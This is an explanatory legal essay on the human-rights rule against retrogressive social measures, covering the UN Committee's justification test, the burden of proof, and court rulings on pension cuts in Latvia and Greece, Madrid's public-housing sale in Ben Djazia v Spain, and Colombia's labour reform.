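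In its 2016 statement, the Committee went further, warning that job cuts, minimum wage freezes and lower social assistance fall disproportionately on low-income families, and that this may amount to discrimination on grounds of social origin or property. But social assistance goes only to people with little money, so any cut falls on them. If that were enough to prove discrimination, a state could never reduce a means-tested benefit, although it could reduce a benefit that rich and poor both receive.

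The Committee wrote that such measures "potentially" result in discrimination, so a reviewer could apply a more sensible test by looking at the whole budget, including what it takes from better-off people. A cut to social assistance would then be easier to defend if the same budget raised taxes on high incomes and spared the poorest claimants.

A government cannot fully justify a cut just by taking the same percentage from everyone's benefit. If it takes 5 per cent from every pension, someone on €2,000 a month loses €100 and someone on €500 loses €25, but the poorer pensioner may have to turn off the heating. In both 2012 and 2016 the Committee required states to ensure that cuts do not disproportionately affect the rights of disadvantaged people. A sliding scale that spared the lowest pensions would be easier to justify because it would treat poorer pensioners differently.

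### Staying above the minimum

Even a necessary and evenly shared cut must leave the minimum core intact. Under the 2012 letter, the policy must also identify either that minimum or a social protection floor, the ILO's term for a basic set of social guarantees. Otherwise, a ministry cannot show that its cuts stay above the minimum.

Once a minimum core is set, a small cut that takes people below it can be more serious than a large cut that leaves them above it. Suppose the minimum for a single adult is €400 a month. A government that reduces a pension from €1,500 to €1,300 may try to justify the cut. If it reduces social assistance from €405 to €395, it has breached the core, although the loss is only a twentieth as large. The outcome depends heavily on the €400 figure, which the government may have chosen itself.

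General Comment No. 19 makes it harder to separate core obligations on social security from other obligations. The core includes access to a scheme that pays enough to cover basic needs. A state that cannot cover every risk, such as illness, unemployment and old age, should select a core group of risks after wide consultation. But the Committee also included in the core a duty to respect existing social security schemes and protect them from unreasonable interference.

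That duty could extend the core well beyond subsistence. An unreasonable cut to a comfortable pension would breach the duty, even if the pensioner still had plenty to live on. The Committee more likely wanted to stop governments from dismantling schemes than to put every existing benefit in the core, but it did not explain how to distinguish dismantling a scheme from reducing a benefit.

### Greater equality, later generations and people outside the system

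These conditions mostly protect benefits that people already have, and some people have none. In many countries, civil servants and factory workers have pensions while street traders and domestic workers do not. If a government cut existing pensions by 5 per cent to fund a basic pension for everyone, that would count as a backward step for current pensioners, whereas leaving street traders without a pension would not count as a backward step for them, even though they are much poorer.

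De Schutter finds it unclear whether a state may take a backward step to increase equality. He thinks the Committee's norms favour the status quo, perhaps because the Committee developed them to guide courts. Judges are better equipped to protect an existing entitlement than to decide how much the better-off should give up for the worse-off.

The conditions leave some room for redistribution. The street traders also have a right to social security, so their gain counts when a government refers to the totality of Covenant rights. General Comment No. 19 requires states to take steps, within their available resources, to cover workers in the informal economy. The High Commissioner expressly accepted that a state may need to reduce some benefits for better-off people to protect the more vulnerable.

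But the High Commissioner was describing a state whose resources had fallen for reasons beyond its control, and which wanted to maintain vulnerable people's existing protection. A government that redistributes in a good year, to people who have never had a pension, does not fit that description. It would have to show that other ways of funding the new pension, such as a tax on high incomes, would be worse for rights. It would also have to address one of the 2007 factors, whether the cut has an "unreasonable impact" on acquired social security rights. A 5 per cent cut to good pensions, with several years' notice, should probably pass if taxes could not raise the money, but halving those pensions overnight probably should not.

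The rule therefore gives existing beneficiaries an advantage, though not a veto. If the government changes the system, it must justify the change to the pensioners, but this particular rule does not require it to explain to the street traders why it leaves the system as it is.

People who are not yet born have even less protection, because they cannot have lost anything. A government that borrows to maintain pensions may leave its successors with interest payments that take money from schools. De Schutter also leaves open whether a state may cut benefits to reduce public debt in the name of fairness between generations. General Comment No. 19 gives such a state some support, because it lists failing to ensure that state pension schemes are financially sustainable among the ways a state can violate the right to social security. A government can therefore breach that right by failing to reform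 pensions in time, as well as by cutting them without good reason.

Concern for later generations would justify almost any cut if it were always a sufficient reason. Today's pensioners are certain to lose from a cut, while the benefit to later generations depends on forecasts of growth, interest rates and birth rates over several decades. Later generations may also be richer. Since fiscal discipline is not a sufficient reason by itself, a government should have to show which rights are at risk, roughly when, and why a smaller cut or a tax rise would not protect them. A credible forecast that a pension fund will run out of money in 12 years comes close to meeting that standard, but a general wish for lower debt does not.

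### Warwick's four models

Some of these difficulties arise because the Committee has never settled what kind of rule this is. Warwick's four models differ in how they relate the rule to the other duties in the Covenant:

- In the component model, the rule is only a part of the duty of progressive realisation.
- In the corollary model, the rule is roughly the opposite of that duty. It can develop some features of its own, but the scope of progressive realisation still limits it.
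- In the composite model, the rule combines several of the Covenant's obligations and principles, and is more independent.
- In the un-coupled model, the rule is a new obligation, and no one can satisfactorily trace its content to the articles of the Covenant.

The models could lead to different results for a state that cuts pensions by 5 per cent while building far more social housing than before. Under the component model, the state may still be making progress overall, in which case it has not breached the rule. Under the corollary model, the pension cut is retrogressive and needs a justification, which the new housing might supply. Under the composite model, the cut could fail because it discriminates, however many homes the state builds. Under the un-coupled model, the Committee could reject the cut simply because it has no end date.

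The choice also affects how easily a government can dispute the rule. By ratifying the Covenant, states agreed to make progress, use their resources and avoid discrimination, so conditions based on those duties have support in the treaty. The time limit is harder to trace to the treaty, because Article 2(1) does not distinguish between temporary and permanent measures. A government could reject that condition and accept the rest of the test. Warwick argues that the lack of a clear "essence" damages the rule's credibility and makes the rule harder for other bodies, such as regional human rights courts, to adopt.

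The 1990 sentence, which is about the pace of progress, fits the component or corollary model best. The later lists look more like composites, and the composite model seems to explain the current test best. It explains why conditions about resources, equality and the minimum core appear together. It also suggests that the time limit has a modest role, as evidence of whether a cut goes further than necessary. A permanent change to an unsustainable pension scheme could then be lawful, but even a two-month cut would be unlawful if it left people without food.

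## How the decision must be made: alternatives, participation and independent review

Three of the six factors in General Comment No. 19 concern how a government reached its decision: whether it examined the alternatives, whether the people affected genuinely took part, and whether there was an independent review at national level. In its 2016 statement on loans, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also called for a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a measure would affect people's rights.

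A cut can fail on grounds like these even if its aim is sound and it saves money, as pension cuts in Latvia and Greece did. Latvia's Constitutional Court applied the Latvian constitution and used the Covenant only to help interpret it. In the Greek case, the European Committee of Social Rights applied the European Social Charter of 1961, a separate treaty that it monitors for the Council of Europe. But both bodies asked much the same questions as the UN Committee does under the Covenant.

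### Latvia's pension law

In the second quarter of 2009, Latvia's economy was shrinking faster than any other in the European Union, and the government had to cut 500 million lats from its budget to qualify for international loans. On 16 June parliament passed a law that reduced old-age pensions by 10 per cent, or by 70 per cent for working pensioners. The reductions were to run from 1 July until the end of 2012, and the government expected them to save 88 million lats in 2009, about a sixth of the total budget cut. More than 9,000 pensioners complained to the Constitutional Court before it asked people to stop, according to *Constitutional Court overrules government on pensions* (Magone, 2009).

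In its *Judgment* (2009), issued on 21 December, the Constitutional Court of Latvia accepted that keeping the social insurance budget sustainable was a legitimate aim and that the cuts would help. The law failed on the question of whether a milder measure would have been enough. Politicians and others had proposed capping pensions at 350 lats, halving the pensions of people with jobs, raising social insurance contributions, and setting a minimum protected from cuts. The Court found that proposals made in the parliamentary debate were "just uttered, not reviewed". The Ministry of Welfare admitted that it had not had time to assess alternatives. According to the bill's explanatory note, the drafters had consulted no experts and the bill might be unconstitutional.

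The Court could not confirm that parliament had chosen the mildest option, because nobody could have worked out the proposals properly in a few days. It did not decide that any of them was better.

The government also blamed its lenders for the cuts, but the Court rejected this argument. It found no pension cuts in the original loan documents. Latvia's pledge to the European Community to cut pensions by 10 and 70 per cent came in a supplementary agreement dated 13 July, almost four weeks after parliament had passed the law. As far as the Court could tell, the lenders had set the savings target and left Latvia to decide how to meet it.

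The law also breached pensioners' legitimate expectations, meaning expectations that the state's conduct had created. Pensioners with jobs had about two weeks to decide whether to resign, although labour law required them to give a month's notice. The Court added that parliament could make a temporary cut of this kind only if it provided for later repayment, and that parliament should have spared some groups or treated them differently.

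The Court declared the cuts void from the day parliament adopted them. Because paying everything at once could have destabilised the budget, it gave the state until 1 March 2010 to stop the deductions and until 1 July 2015 to repay the money. DW's *No pension cuts* (2009) reported that the ruling cast doubt on a €7.5 billion bailout, but the US Embassy in Riga's *Latvia* (2009), a diplomatic cable sent the next day, concluded that the ruling complicated the budget without wrecking it.

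### Greece's pension cuts

The Greek case concerned a series of cuts. In January 2012 a federation of pensioners of IKA-ETAM, a Greek social insurance fund, complained to the European Committee about laws that Greece had passed in 2010 and 2011. The Greek Government's *Submissions of the Government on the Merits* (2012) listed the main changes:

- From August 2010, the state deducted 3 to 14 per cent from pensions above €1,400 a month.
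- From August 2011, most pensioners under 60 lost a further 6 to 10 per cent if they still received more than €1,700.
- From November 2011, pensioners over 55 lost 20 per cent of anything above €1,200, and those under 55 lost 40 per cent of anything above €1,000.
- Christmas, Easter and holiday bonuses came to €800 a year in total, mostly for people aged 60 or over with pensions of no more than €2,500 a month.

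The November 2011 cut alone could cost a 70-year-old with a pension of €1,700 about €100 a month. In January 2012, the state also cut the part of a pension above €1,300 by 12 per cent.

The European Committee found a breach of Article 12(3) of the Charter, which requires states to endeavour to raise their social security systems progressively to a higher level. It sent its decision to the parties on 20 December 2012, according to the Council of Europe's *Processed complaints*. *Federation of employed pensioners of Greece (IKA–ETAM) v. Greece, Complaint No. 76/2012* (2014), a draft resolution from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, gives the reasoning. The European Committee accepted some of the cuts individually, including those to holiday bonuses and to sufficiently high pensions. It objected to the cumulative effect of the cuts, which would seriously lower many pensioners'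 living standards. Greece had not contested the federation's account of that effect.

The European Committee accepted that Greece had to act urgently, but found that the government had not done "the minimum level of research and analysis" needed to judge the full impact on vulnerable groups. The government had not discussed the available studies with pensioners' organisations or investigated whether other measures could have limited the combined effect.

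The government's submissions to the European Committee have the same gap. They contain no estimate of how much income pensioners would lose from all the cuts together, or how many would become poor. They do list exemptions for people with low pensions or severe disabilities. They also include projections of pension spending up to 2060, which put the cost at 14.6 per cent of national output after the reforms, compared with 24.1 per cent in an earlier forecast.

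Greek pensioners gained much less from this decision than Latvian pensioners did from theirs. The resolution noted Greece's reply and looked forward to Greece reporting that it had put things right, but did not require repayment. In the reply, Greece described its measures as the product of a long social dialogue. It had protected pensions below €1,000 from January 2013, and cut higher ones by another 5 to 20 per cent. More than ten years after the decision, the Greek Government was still reporting on the complaint in its *Report for Findings 2023* (2023), and the European Committee had reserved its position on Greece's compliance three times.

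In 2015, Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further. According to *Pension Cuts Declared Unconstitutional*, it applied the Greek constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights and struck down two rounds of pension cuts from 2012 because parliament, two years into the crisis, had made them without a thorough study. It upheld the cuts of 2010 and 2011 as emergency measures. According to *Judicial Review of Pension Cuts*, the state may omit such a study only in extreme situations. The court limited the retroactive effect of its ruling to the plaintiffs and people who had already taken legal action.

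The two bodies therefore disagreed about whether an emergency excuses a lack of research. The Greek court's view is easier to defend for the first cuts, in May 2010, when the state was close to financial collapse, than for those of October 2011, when the government had had almost 18 months to study what it was doing.

### Examining the alternatives

A good record of alternatives is written before the decision. For each realistic alternative, it should estimate how much money the state would save or raise, show who would lose, and explain why the government rejected it. The Greek Council of State also wanted parliament to start with the causes of each pension fund's shortfall, including losses from the state's write-down of its own bonds. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether cutting pensions would solve the problem.

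The options must include ways to raise revenue, since the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights counts changes in tax policy among the alternatives a state must consider. In Latvia, some members of parliament suggested collecting existing taxes more effectively. The Ministry of Finance told the Court that unpaid social insurance contributions came to 108 million lats for the first eight months of 2009, more than the pension cuts were meant to save that year. Much of this debt may have been impossible to collect from failing companies, but a proper study would have estimated how much the state could recover.

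A government can appear to meet this condition by considering only alternatives that are sure to be rejected. A ministry that wants to cut pensions by 10 per cent, for example, might compare this with a 30 per cent cut and with letting the pension fund run dry. A reviewer can check whether the comparison includes the options that critics were proposing at the time.

### Genuine participation

The Court concluded that the participation of Latvia's social partners and pensioners was "just formal", even though the government had an agreement dated 11 June 2009 with trade unions, employers, local governments and the national pensioners' federation. The trade unions told the Court that they had to sign or accept that Latvia would not get the loan. The head of the pensioners' federation received the text at 22.20 on 11 June, too late to propose changes. Two days earlier, the federation had agreed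 a milder plan with the welfare minister, with a 20 per cent cut for working pensioners who received more than 100 lats, but the cabinet had not accepted it.

According to the High Commissioner, participation means that people can express their needs and concerns and influence the decision. To show this, a government would need proof that it sent out the proposal and supporting studies while it could still change the plan. It would also need the responses it received and a record of what it changed in response or why it refused to make changes. Participation does not give anyone a veto. Pensioners will usually oppose a pension cut, and a government that estimates the cost of their counter-proposal and rejects it for good reasons has still consulted them.

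Genuine consultation can also leave people out. Pensioners in Latvia and Greece had national federations, but street traders with no pension may have no organisation for the government to invite. If a government consults only organised groups, most of the responses on its record may come from people who already have the most protection.

### Independent review

It is unclear whether the Committee requires that a review take place or only that one be available. It asks whether "there was" an independent review, which suggests that somebody must have examined the measure. A report on water to the UN Human Rights Council calls for mechanisms that ensure the possibility of such a review, along with remedies for victims. Under that wording, a court that accepts complaints could be enough, even if nobody complains.

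It is also unsettled when the review should take place. A review before the cut can prevent the harm, but the government may ignore it. In Latvia, parliament's law office advised that there was too little information to regard the bill as the mildest way to save money, and parliament passed it anyway. The Constitutional Court could strike the law down, but pensioners had been losing money for almost six months by the time it ruled.

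The Latvian law also required the cabinet to reconsider the cuts twice a year and report to parliament. This was a sensible safeguard for a temporary measure, but the cabinet was reviewing its own policy, so the review was not independent. A consultant hired by a ministry to check its arithmetic would be little better. A convincing record would show that the government did not control the reviewer, that the reviewer could see the underlying data and question the policy itself, and that the government published the findings with its response.

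### Assessing the impact beforehand

The Committee's 2016 statement requires a human rights impact assessment only for loans with conditions. For other cuts, a similar duty probably follows from the older requirement of "the most careful consideration", since a government can hardly consider a cut carefully without examining how it will affect people.

An assessment should identify the groups affected, compare their incomes before and after the cut, and show who would fall below the minimum. The government should publish its methods so that others can check them. The Greek Council of State wanted the government to add the effects of pension cuts to those of higher taxes and prices, reduced health benefits, and unemployment in the family. A government can easily avoid this by assessing each cut separately or by reporting the effect on an average pensioner, but either method would have missed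 the European Committee's main concern about Greece.

Even a modest assessment might have caught several faults in the Latvian law. People over retirement age who still received a disability pension kept all of it, while those who had moved to an old-age pension lost part of theirs, and parliament had to amend the law in September. The 70 per cent deduction could also exceed a pensioner's earnings, so having a job could leave someone worse off. From July to September, this deduction saved 12.7 million lats, about a third less than the government had planned.

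### Reviewing a budget without writing one

Judges have good reasons to concentrate on the process. If a court strikes down a pension cut because a tax rise would be fairer, it has in effect chosen a tax policy, although it wasn't elected to do so and has seen only a small part of the budget. The Latvian Court said that it could not take parliament's place or advise it on how to allocate public money. The Greek Council of State considered the choice of specific cuts to be, in principle, beyond its review. A court can still check whether a study exists, when it was written and whether it covers the obvious options. If the study is missing, the court can send the decision back to parliament, which can then vote with better information.

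In practice, process and substance are hard to separate, because a court cannot tell whether a study is thorough without knowing something about the subject. The Latvian judges examined the budget in detail. They traced much of the shortfall to a parental benefit that parliament had moved into the social insurance system in 2008 without raising contributions, and calculated that the pension savings planned for 2009 would pay for about 13 months of that benefit.

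The main objection to process review is that a well-documented bad decision will pass. Suppose Latvia had spent six months on its pension law, costed ten alternatives, held public hearings and then adopted the same cuts. Pensioners would have lost just as much each month. A finance ministry can also produce far more studies than a pensioners' federation can afford to answer, so the required paperwork may help the stronger side.

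Defenders of process review reply that it does not replace limits on the content of a decision. Better preparation alone would not have saved the Latvian law, because the Court also required repayment and different treatment for some groups. Under the Greek judgment, pensions must allow a dignified life, however well the government has studied the cuts. The European Committee has held that older people's income should not fall below half the national median, adjusted for household size. The Committee's own test includes necessity and the minimum core. In December 2013, Portugal's Constitutional Court rejected a pension cut because it breached legitimate expectations.

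This reply only partly succeeds, because limits of this kind mostly stop extreme or abrupt cuts, and many bad decisions are neither. A government could, with plenty of notice, reduce a pension from €1,500 to €1,300, which is still well above any minimum, even though a small tax on high incomes would have done less harm.

If a government's own paper shows that a tax would have raised as much as a cut saved, with less harm, a reviewer can use the paper to argue that the cut was unnecessary. Governments may therefore write less down. The Latvian Court cited a warning in the bill's explanatory note as evidence that nobody had properly analysed the law, and a more cautious ministry might have left the warning out. Process review can discourage this only if missing analysis counts against the government at least as heavily as unfavourable analysis. The Latvian Court and the European Committee both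 held the lack of analysis against the state, without requiring pensioners to prove that a better option existed.

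## Who must prove the case: the presumption and the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when neither side can prove its case. If a government makes a cut without ever studying the alternatives, it cannot prove that the cut was necessary, and the people who lose money usually cannot prove otherwise.

### How the burden moves

Under the Committee's later general comments, a dispute about a cut has four stages:

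1. The claimant, who may be an individual or an organisation, shows that the state has taken a backward step, for example by comparing the old rate of a benefit with the new one.
2. The presumption arises, so the reviewer treats the step as a breach unless the state can justify it.
3. The state tries to rebut the presumption by showing that it met the conditions on resources, alternatives, equality and so on.
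4. The reviewer decides whether the state has succeeded. If the reviewer is still in doubt, the state loses.

The Committee first put the burden on the state in its 1999 general comment on education. General Comment No. 3 had not done so. Warwick surmises that under the 1990 sentence a claimant would in practice have had to prove everything, including that the government had not considered the measure carefully. A pensioner, for example, could hardly prove that a ministry never discussed a measure.

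The Committee went further in *An Evaluation of the Obligation to Take Steps to the "Maximum of Available Resources"* (2007), a statement issued a year before the UN adopted the complaints procedure. It also put the burden of proof on a state that takes no steps at all. A government that has never built any public housing would therefore have to explain itself, even though it has not gone backwards.

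### The same file under two burdens

Suppose a government cuts a €600 monthly benefit by 10 per cent. 400,000 people receive it, so the cut saves €60 × 12 × 400,000 = €288 million a year. The government's file contains the old rate, the new rate and the expected saving, but no study of alternatives. An organisation of claimants believes a small tax on high incomes would have raised as much.

If the organisation has the burden of proof, it must show that the tax would have worked. It needs to know how many people earn above the threshold, how much they would pay and how much they would avoid. The finance ministry holds most of those figures and has never analysed them. The organisation therefore cannot prove its claim, and the cut stands.

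If the state has the burden, it must show that it examined the alternatives and had good reasons to prefer the cut. The file contains no evidence of this, so the cut fails the test. The evidence is the same whichever side has the burden, and nobody has found out whether the tax would have been better.

The burden of proof also determines who bears the loss while the evidence is gathered. Suppose a proper study takes six months. Suspending the cut for that long would lose the government €144 million in savings, and continuing it would take the same amount from recipients, or €360 each. A treasury can usually borrow for six months, but someone living on €540 a month usually cannot. This favours suspending the cut until the study is done, unless the state is about to run out of money.

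### Producing evidence and persuading the reviewer

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. A burden of production requires a party to put forward some evidence. A burden of persuasion requires a party to convince the reviewer, and that party loses if the reviewer remains undecided. One party may have both burdens, or a legal system may divide them between the parties.

Suppose the government in the example finds a two-page memo, written before the cut, in which an official rejected the tax because it would take too long to collect. The memo contains no figures. Whether it saves the cut depends on which burden the state has:

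| What the file contains | Claimant must persuade | State must produce evidence, then claimant must persuade | State must persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study of alternatives | Cut stands | Cut falls | Cut falls |
| Two-page memo without figures | Cut stands | Cut probably stands | Cut probably falls |
| Full study showing that the tax would raise only €100 million | Cut stands | Cut stands | Cut probably stands |

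According to Warwick, the Committee has given no guidance on whether states have a burden of production, a burden of persuasion or both. It also has not explained whether the burden covers only facts, such as the likely revenue from a tax, or also legal judgments, such as whether a cut is proportionate. He thinks facts and legal judgments are hard to separate in human rights cases.

The Committee usually says that the state has the burden of "proving" its justification, which fits a burden of persuasion better than a burden of producing evidence. If the state only had to produce some evidence, almost any memo would be enough, and the presumption would require little more than giving reasons.

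The phrase "strong presumption" is also unclear. Warwick suggests it could mean that the state needs stronger proof than usual, or that the reviewer should defer less to the state's reasons. If the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that no milder option existed, the state wins if the standard is "more likely than not" but loses if it is 75 per cent. The Committee has not chosen between these meanings or set a figure.

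In General Comment No. 19, the Committee placed most of the burden of proof on the state but did not specify who must prove that a backward step occurred or that it was deliberate. It makes sense for the claimant to prove the backward step. The uncertainty over who must prove deliberateness is more serious because it could prevent the burden from ever shifting to the state.

In the benefit example, the file shows that the government wanted to save €288 million, but not that it wanted to make anyone poorer. If claimants have to prove that the government intended to reduce their protection, they will probably lose before the presumption arises, and the state will never have to account for the missing study. If they only have to prove that the government meant to adopt the cut, the law itself is enough to prove it.

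### Why the state has to prove it

The main argument for putting the burden on the state is that it knows more. Warwick points out that governments hold the information and often have large teams of analysts, which he thinks easily justifies close scrutiny. The state can also afford evidence more easily than the people affected. Each recipient in the example loses €720 a year, far too little to pay for an economic study, although together they lose €288 million. The ministry can commission one study that covers everybody.

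These arguments are weaker for a poor state whose finance ministry has few economists. Such a state might make a sensible cut and lose because nobody had time to document it. The Committee partly addressed this in the 2007 statement by listing factors for judging a state's claim that it lacked resources, including the country's level of development, whether it is in recession, and other serious demands on its money, such as a recent natural disaster. But the Committee also considers whether the state looked for low-cost options and whether it refused foreign help without sufficient reason. A small ministry could probably rely on a simpler study than Germany's could, but it would still need to show that it had looked for cheaper ways to protect people.

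### Reasonableness and the choice of policy

In individual complaints, the presumption must be compatible with the reasonableness standard in Article 8(4) of the Optional Protocol, which lets states choose among a range of policies. Warwick described this standard as a key reassurance to states and expected it to make the Committee's reasoning less clear.

Several policies can be reasonable at once. The government in the example might reasonably cut the benefit, tax high incomes or postpone a new motorway. If any reasonable choice is good enough, the government can choose the cut, and the presumption achieves very little. If it must choose the option that does least harm to rights, it loses the choice that Article 8(4) protects. The Committee's 2007 statement gives support to both positions. The Committee said it would consider whether a state had adopted the option that least restricts Covenant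 rights, but it also promised always to respect states' margin of appreciation.

The two rules are compatible if the burden of proof settles who has to explain the cut and reasonableness settles how good the explanation must be. The state would then have to show that it had compared the realistic options and had a defensible reason for its choice, but not that the choice was the best one. It would fail if it had done no study, but with a good study it could choose among several options, including some that a claimant would dislike. The Committee took roughly this approach when it first applied the rule against backward steps to an individual complaint.

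### The sale of Madrid's public housing

That complaint was *Ben Djazia and Bellili v Spain*. According to the Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2017), Mohamed Ben Djazia moved into a rented room in Madrid in 1998. Between 1999 and 2011 he applied for public housing 13 times without success. Naouel Bellili joined him when they married in 2009, and they had two children. His unemployment benefit ended in June 2012, and the family could no longer pay the rent. The lease expired that August, and when they stayed, the landlady went to court.

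In May 2013 the court ordered their eviction. It also asked the social services to report within 20 days on how they would protect the family, but there is no record of a timely reply. The eviction took place on 3 October 2013, when the children were about one and three. The family spent ten days in a short-stay shelter and then slept in their car for four days, until an acquaintance took them in.

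Spain argued that this was a private dispute between a landlady and her tenants. It said social services had helped as far as their resources allowed, and blamed Ben Djazia's attitude for much of the family's financial trouble. It added that Madrid's regional housing agency received about 8,000 applications a year and allocated about 260 homes in the city.

The Committee accepted that the landlady had legitimate reasons for the eviction. But the eviction left a family homeless, so Spain had to show that it had taken all reasonable measures, to the maximum of its available resources, and still could not house them. The Committee considered this duty even greater because young children were involved.

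Spain's claim that it lacked homes was hard to reconcile with the regional agency's sales in 2013. To balance its budget, the agency had sold 2,935 homes and other properties to a private company for €201 million. That equalled about 11 years of allocations at 260 a year. GI-ESCR's *Tenants' right to adequate housing is recognized by the UN Committee*, a summary by an advocacy group, puts the agency's total stock at 20,600 homes, so it had sold about 14 per cent of them. The city's own housing agency sold 1,860 of its 4,700 homes in the same year. ESCR-Net's *Tenants' right to adequate housing is recognized by the UN Committee* reports that Spain's national housing budget fell by more than half between 2008 and 2013. ESCR-Net had made a submission in the case.

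The family had only to point to the sale, which they did by citing an Amnesty International report. Spain did not dispute the sale, but it did not explain why the agency had sold homes when demand far exceeded supply, or why selling them was the most suitable way to realise Covenant rights. It also did not argue that it had refused the family because an emergency plan gave priority to people in greater need. The Committee concluded that Spain had "not convincingly explained" why the backward step was necessary.

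Spain might have been able to show that keeping the homes would not have housed this family any sooner, because tenants already lived in most of them, or that the €201 million prevented cuts to health or education. Because Spain bore the burden of proof, the Committee did not need to consider explanations that Spain had not offered. Otherwise, the family would have had to disprove them.

The Committee also did not require the family to show that they would have received one of the homes. It called the sale retrogressive without separately considering deliberateness or asking whether anyone in Madrid had intended to reduce people's protection. This suggests that a deliberate measure is enough, even without that intent, although the Committee did not say so.

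The Committee found that Spain had violated the right to adequate housing in Article 11(1), both on its own and together with the duties on available resources and protection of the family. The violation was the eviction without alternative housing. The Committee did not treat the unexplained sale as a separate violation, but the sale helped to defeat Spain's defence. Warwick (2018), in *Djazia and Bellili v Spain*, still called this the Committee's strongest finding of non-retrogression up to then.

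The remedies concerned the eviction. The Committee recommended that Spain give the family compensation, legal costs and, if they still needed one, a home. It also told Spain to let judges consider the consequences of an eviction, to coordinate courts with social services, and to draw up a housing plan for people on low incomes. It did not ask Spain to reverse the sale or to justify future ones.

In this case the family's loss coincided with a wider reduction in public housing. The case would be harder if someone had lost protection without a general decline across the country. According to Warwick, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided in *Five Pensioners v Peru* (2003) that it could find a violation against individuals while rejecting a claim of general decline. In 2019 he was unsure whether the Committee could take the same position.

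In later housing complaints, claimants have had an easier way to win. In *López Albán v Spain* (2019), a mother of six had paid rent for a year before discovering that her supposed landlord was a fraudster who did not own the flat. The Committee found that Spain had evicted the family without securing adequate alternative housing or first assessing whether the eviction was proportionate. It also objected to a rule that excluded her from public housing because she had occupied a home without legal title. None of these findings required a comparison with an earlier level of protection. Housing still dominates the complaints, and a family facing eviction has little reason to argue retrogression if it can win without it.

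### Colombia's version of the test

Colombia's Constitutional Court applies a similar presumption, and its judgments bind the state. In *Sentencia C-038/04* (2004), the court considered a challenge to a labour reform, Law 789 of 2002. The reform moved the start of night work from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m., so evening workers lost a supplement. It also reduced the supplement for Sundays and public holidays from 100 to 75 per cent of normal pay, and lowered the compensation for unfair dismissal. Both sides seemed to agree that the new rules were less favourable to workers.

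The Court began with acquired rights, which a person holds once they have met all the legal conditions for them. A new law cannot take these rights away, but it can change the rules for people who only expected to qualify later. The Court reasoned that otherwise somebody could object to almost any new law, and the legal system could hardly change. The reform did not affect acquired rights, and its defenders argued that Congress was therefore free to adopt it.

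The Court disagreed. Citing the Committee's general comments, it held that a retreat from the level of protection already reached is presumed unconstitutional, and that the authorities must show "imperious reasons" that make it necessary. It had applied this standard in 2002 to a rule that excluded the parents of some soldiers and police officers from their health scheme. It found no such reason and ruled that parents who could not join another scheme should keep their cover.

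The labour reform was harder to judge because economists disagreed about its effects. Some expected lower labour costs to create jobs, while others expected lower pay to reduce spending and make unemployment worse. The Court decided to accept Congress's economic arguments unless they were manifestly unreasonable. In return, it would check three things:

- Congress had based the measures on a careful study.
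- Congress had analysed the alternatives and found none that was equally effective and less harmful to workers.
- The loss to workers was not excessive compared with the gain in employment.

The government had substantial evidence for the bill. Unemployment was 16 per cent when it presented the bill, and it forecast 640,000 new jobs over four years. Its economic study attributed 52,600 jobs a year to the lower supplements and 78,900 to cheaper dismissals. The national audit office predicted only about 200,000 jobs in total, with worse pay and less security. The Court sided with Congress because Congress was the elected body, and upheld the provisions on working hours, supplements and dismissal.

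A review clause also helped the government. After two years, a commission that included workers and employers would evaluate the reform, and the government would have to propose amending or repealing any measure that had not created jobs. The Court treated this as evidence that Congress did not want to restrict workers' rights longer than necessary. It noted that employment had risen by 5.7 per cent in a year, but acknowledged that it was hard to attribute the rise to the reform.

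The Court checked alternatives less strictly than its own test suggests. It explained at length why Congress expected the reform to work, but wrote little about milder options that Congress had considered and rejected. In practice, the state seems to have had a fairly heavy burden to produce evidence and a light burden to persuade. Spain failed in *Ben Djazia* because it offered hardly any explanation, so that case does not show whether the Committee would have been stricter with a record like Colombia's. *The Principle of Progressivity in Colombia*, written after the law had been in force for 20 years, argues that the reform harmed workers' rights and calls the principle an ineffective protection for them.

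The Corte Constitucional still uses the test. In judgment C-323 of 2025, it considered a law that increased the payments required under a transfer scheme in the electricity sector. It found no evidence that the increase would prevent, delay or reverse Colombia's work on climate change. Because nobody had shown a backward step in environmental protection, the challenge on that ground failed at the first stage.

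In judgment C-063 of 2026, the Corte Constitucional explained why the duty not to go backwards is easier for judges to apply than the other duties of progressive realisation. It requires the state to refrain from something, so the Court can identify a breach by applying its non-regression test. The duties to make progress require the state to act, and it is harder for a court to decide how much action is enough.

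### How often the Committee applies the rule

The Committee has rarely made states prove their case. Warwick found only nine mentions of the rule in the Committee's concluding observations in the five years after the 2007–08 financial crisis, although many governments were cutting social spending.

Part of the explanation is that the Committee seldom asked for the evidence, and a state is unlikely to lose for failing to justify a cut if it isn't clearly asked to do so. The Committee's guidelines for state reports did not request information about retrogression, and only three of the 207 lists of questions that Warwick examined explicitly asked about potentially retrogressive measures. The Committee asked Spain how far its austerity measures had taken account of the 2012 letter. It asked Greece and Portugal a more general question, without reminding them that they had the burden of proof,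 and both replied with broad accounts of their national situation.

The Committee also has too little time, because it would have to work through at least five stages of proof during a six-hour examination that also covers every other Covenant right. The shortest gap between an OECD country's last two reviews was 5.5 years. On average, OECD countries received the Committee's findings five years and one month after they entered recession. Ireland had three governments between the start of its austerity measures and its review, so the ministers who answered for a cut were not necessarily those who had made it.

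Warwick concludes that in practice individuals and civil society bear the risk of losing when nobody proves the case, although the Committee's own guidance places that risk on the state. Complaints under the Protocol are faster, and the first five rulings took just over two years on average. The Committee can also ask a state to report on its progress a year or two after a review, but this helps only if the Committee had made a clear finding on retrogression.

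The pace of reviews has not improved since his study. At its February 2026 rate of four countries a session, with two sessions a year, the Committee would need five years to clear its backlog of 40 reports and more than 21 years to examine all 173 parties once.

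## Portugal's Constitutional Court and the austerity cuts

Portugal's Constitutional Court (the Court) reviewed five years of austerity laws under three general principles of the Portuguese constitution: proportional equality, proportionality and the protection of legitimate expectations. It did not use a presumption against backward steps or apply the Covenant's test. Canotilho, Violante and Lanceiro, who all worked at the Court as law clerks, describe twelve of its rulings in *Austerity measures under judicial scrutiny* (2015) and conclude that it struck cuts down for breaching principles like these, not specific rights.

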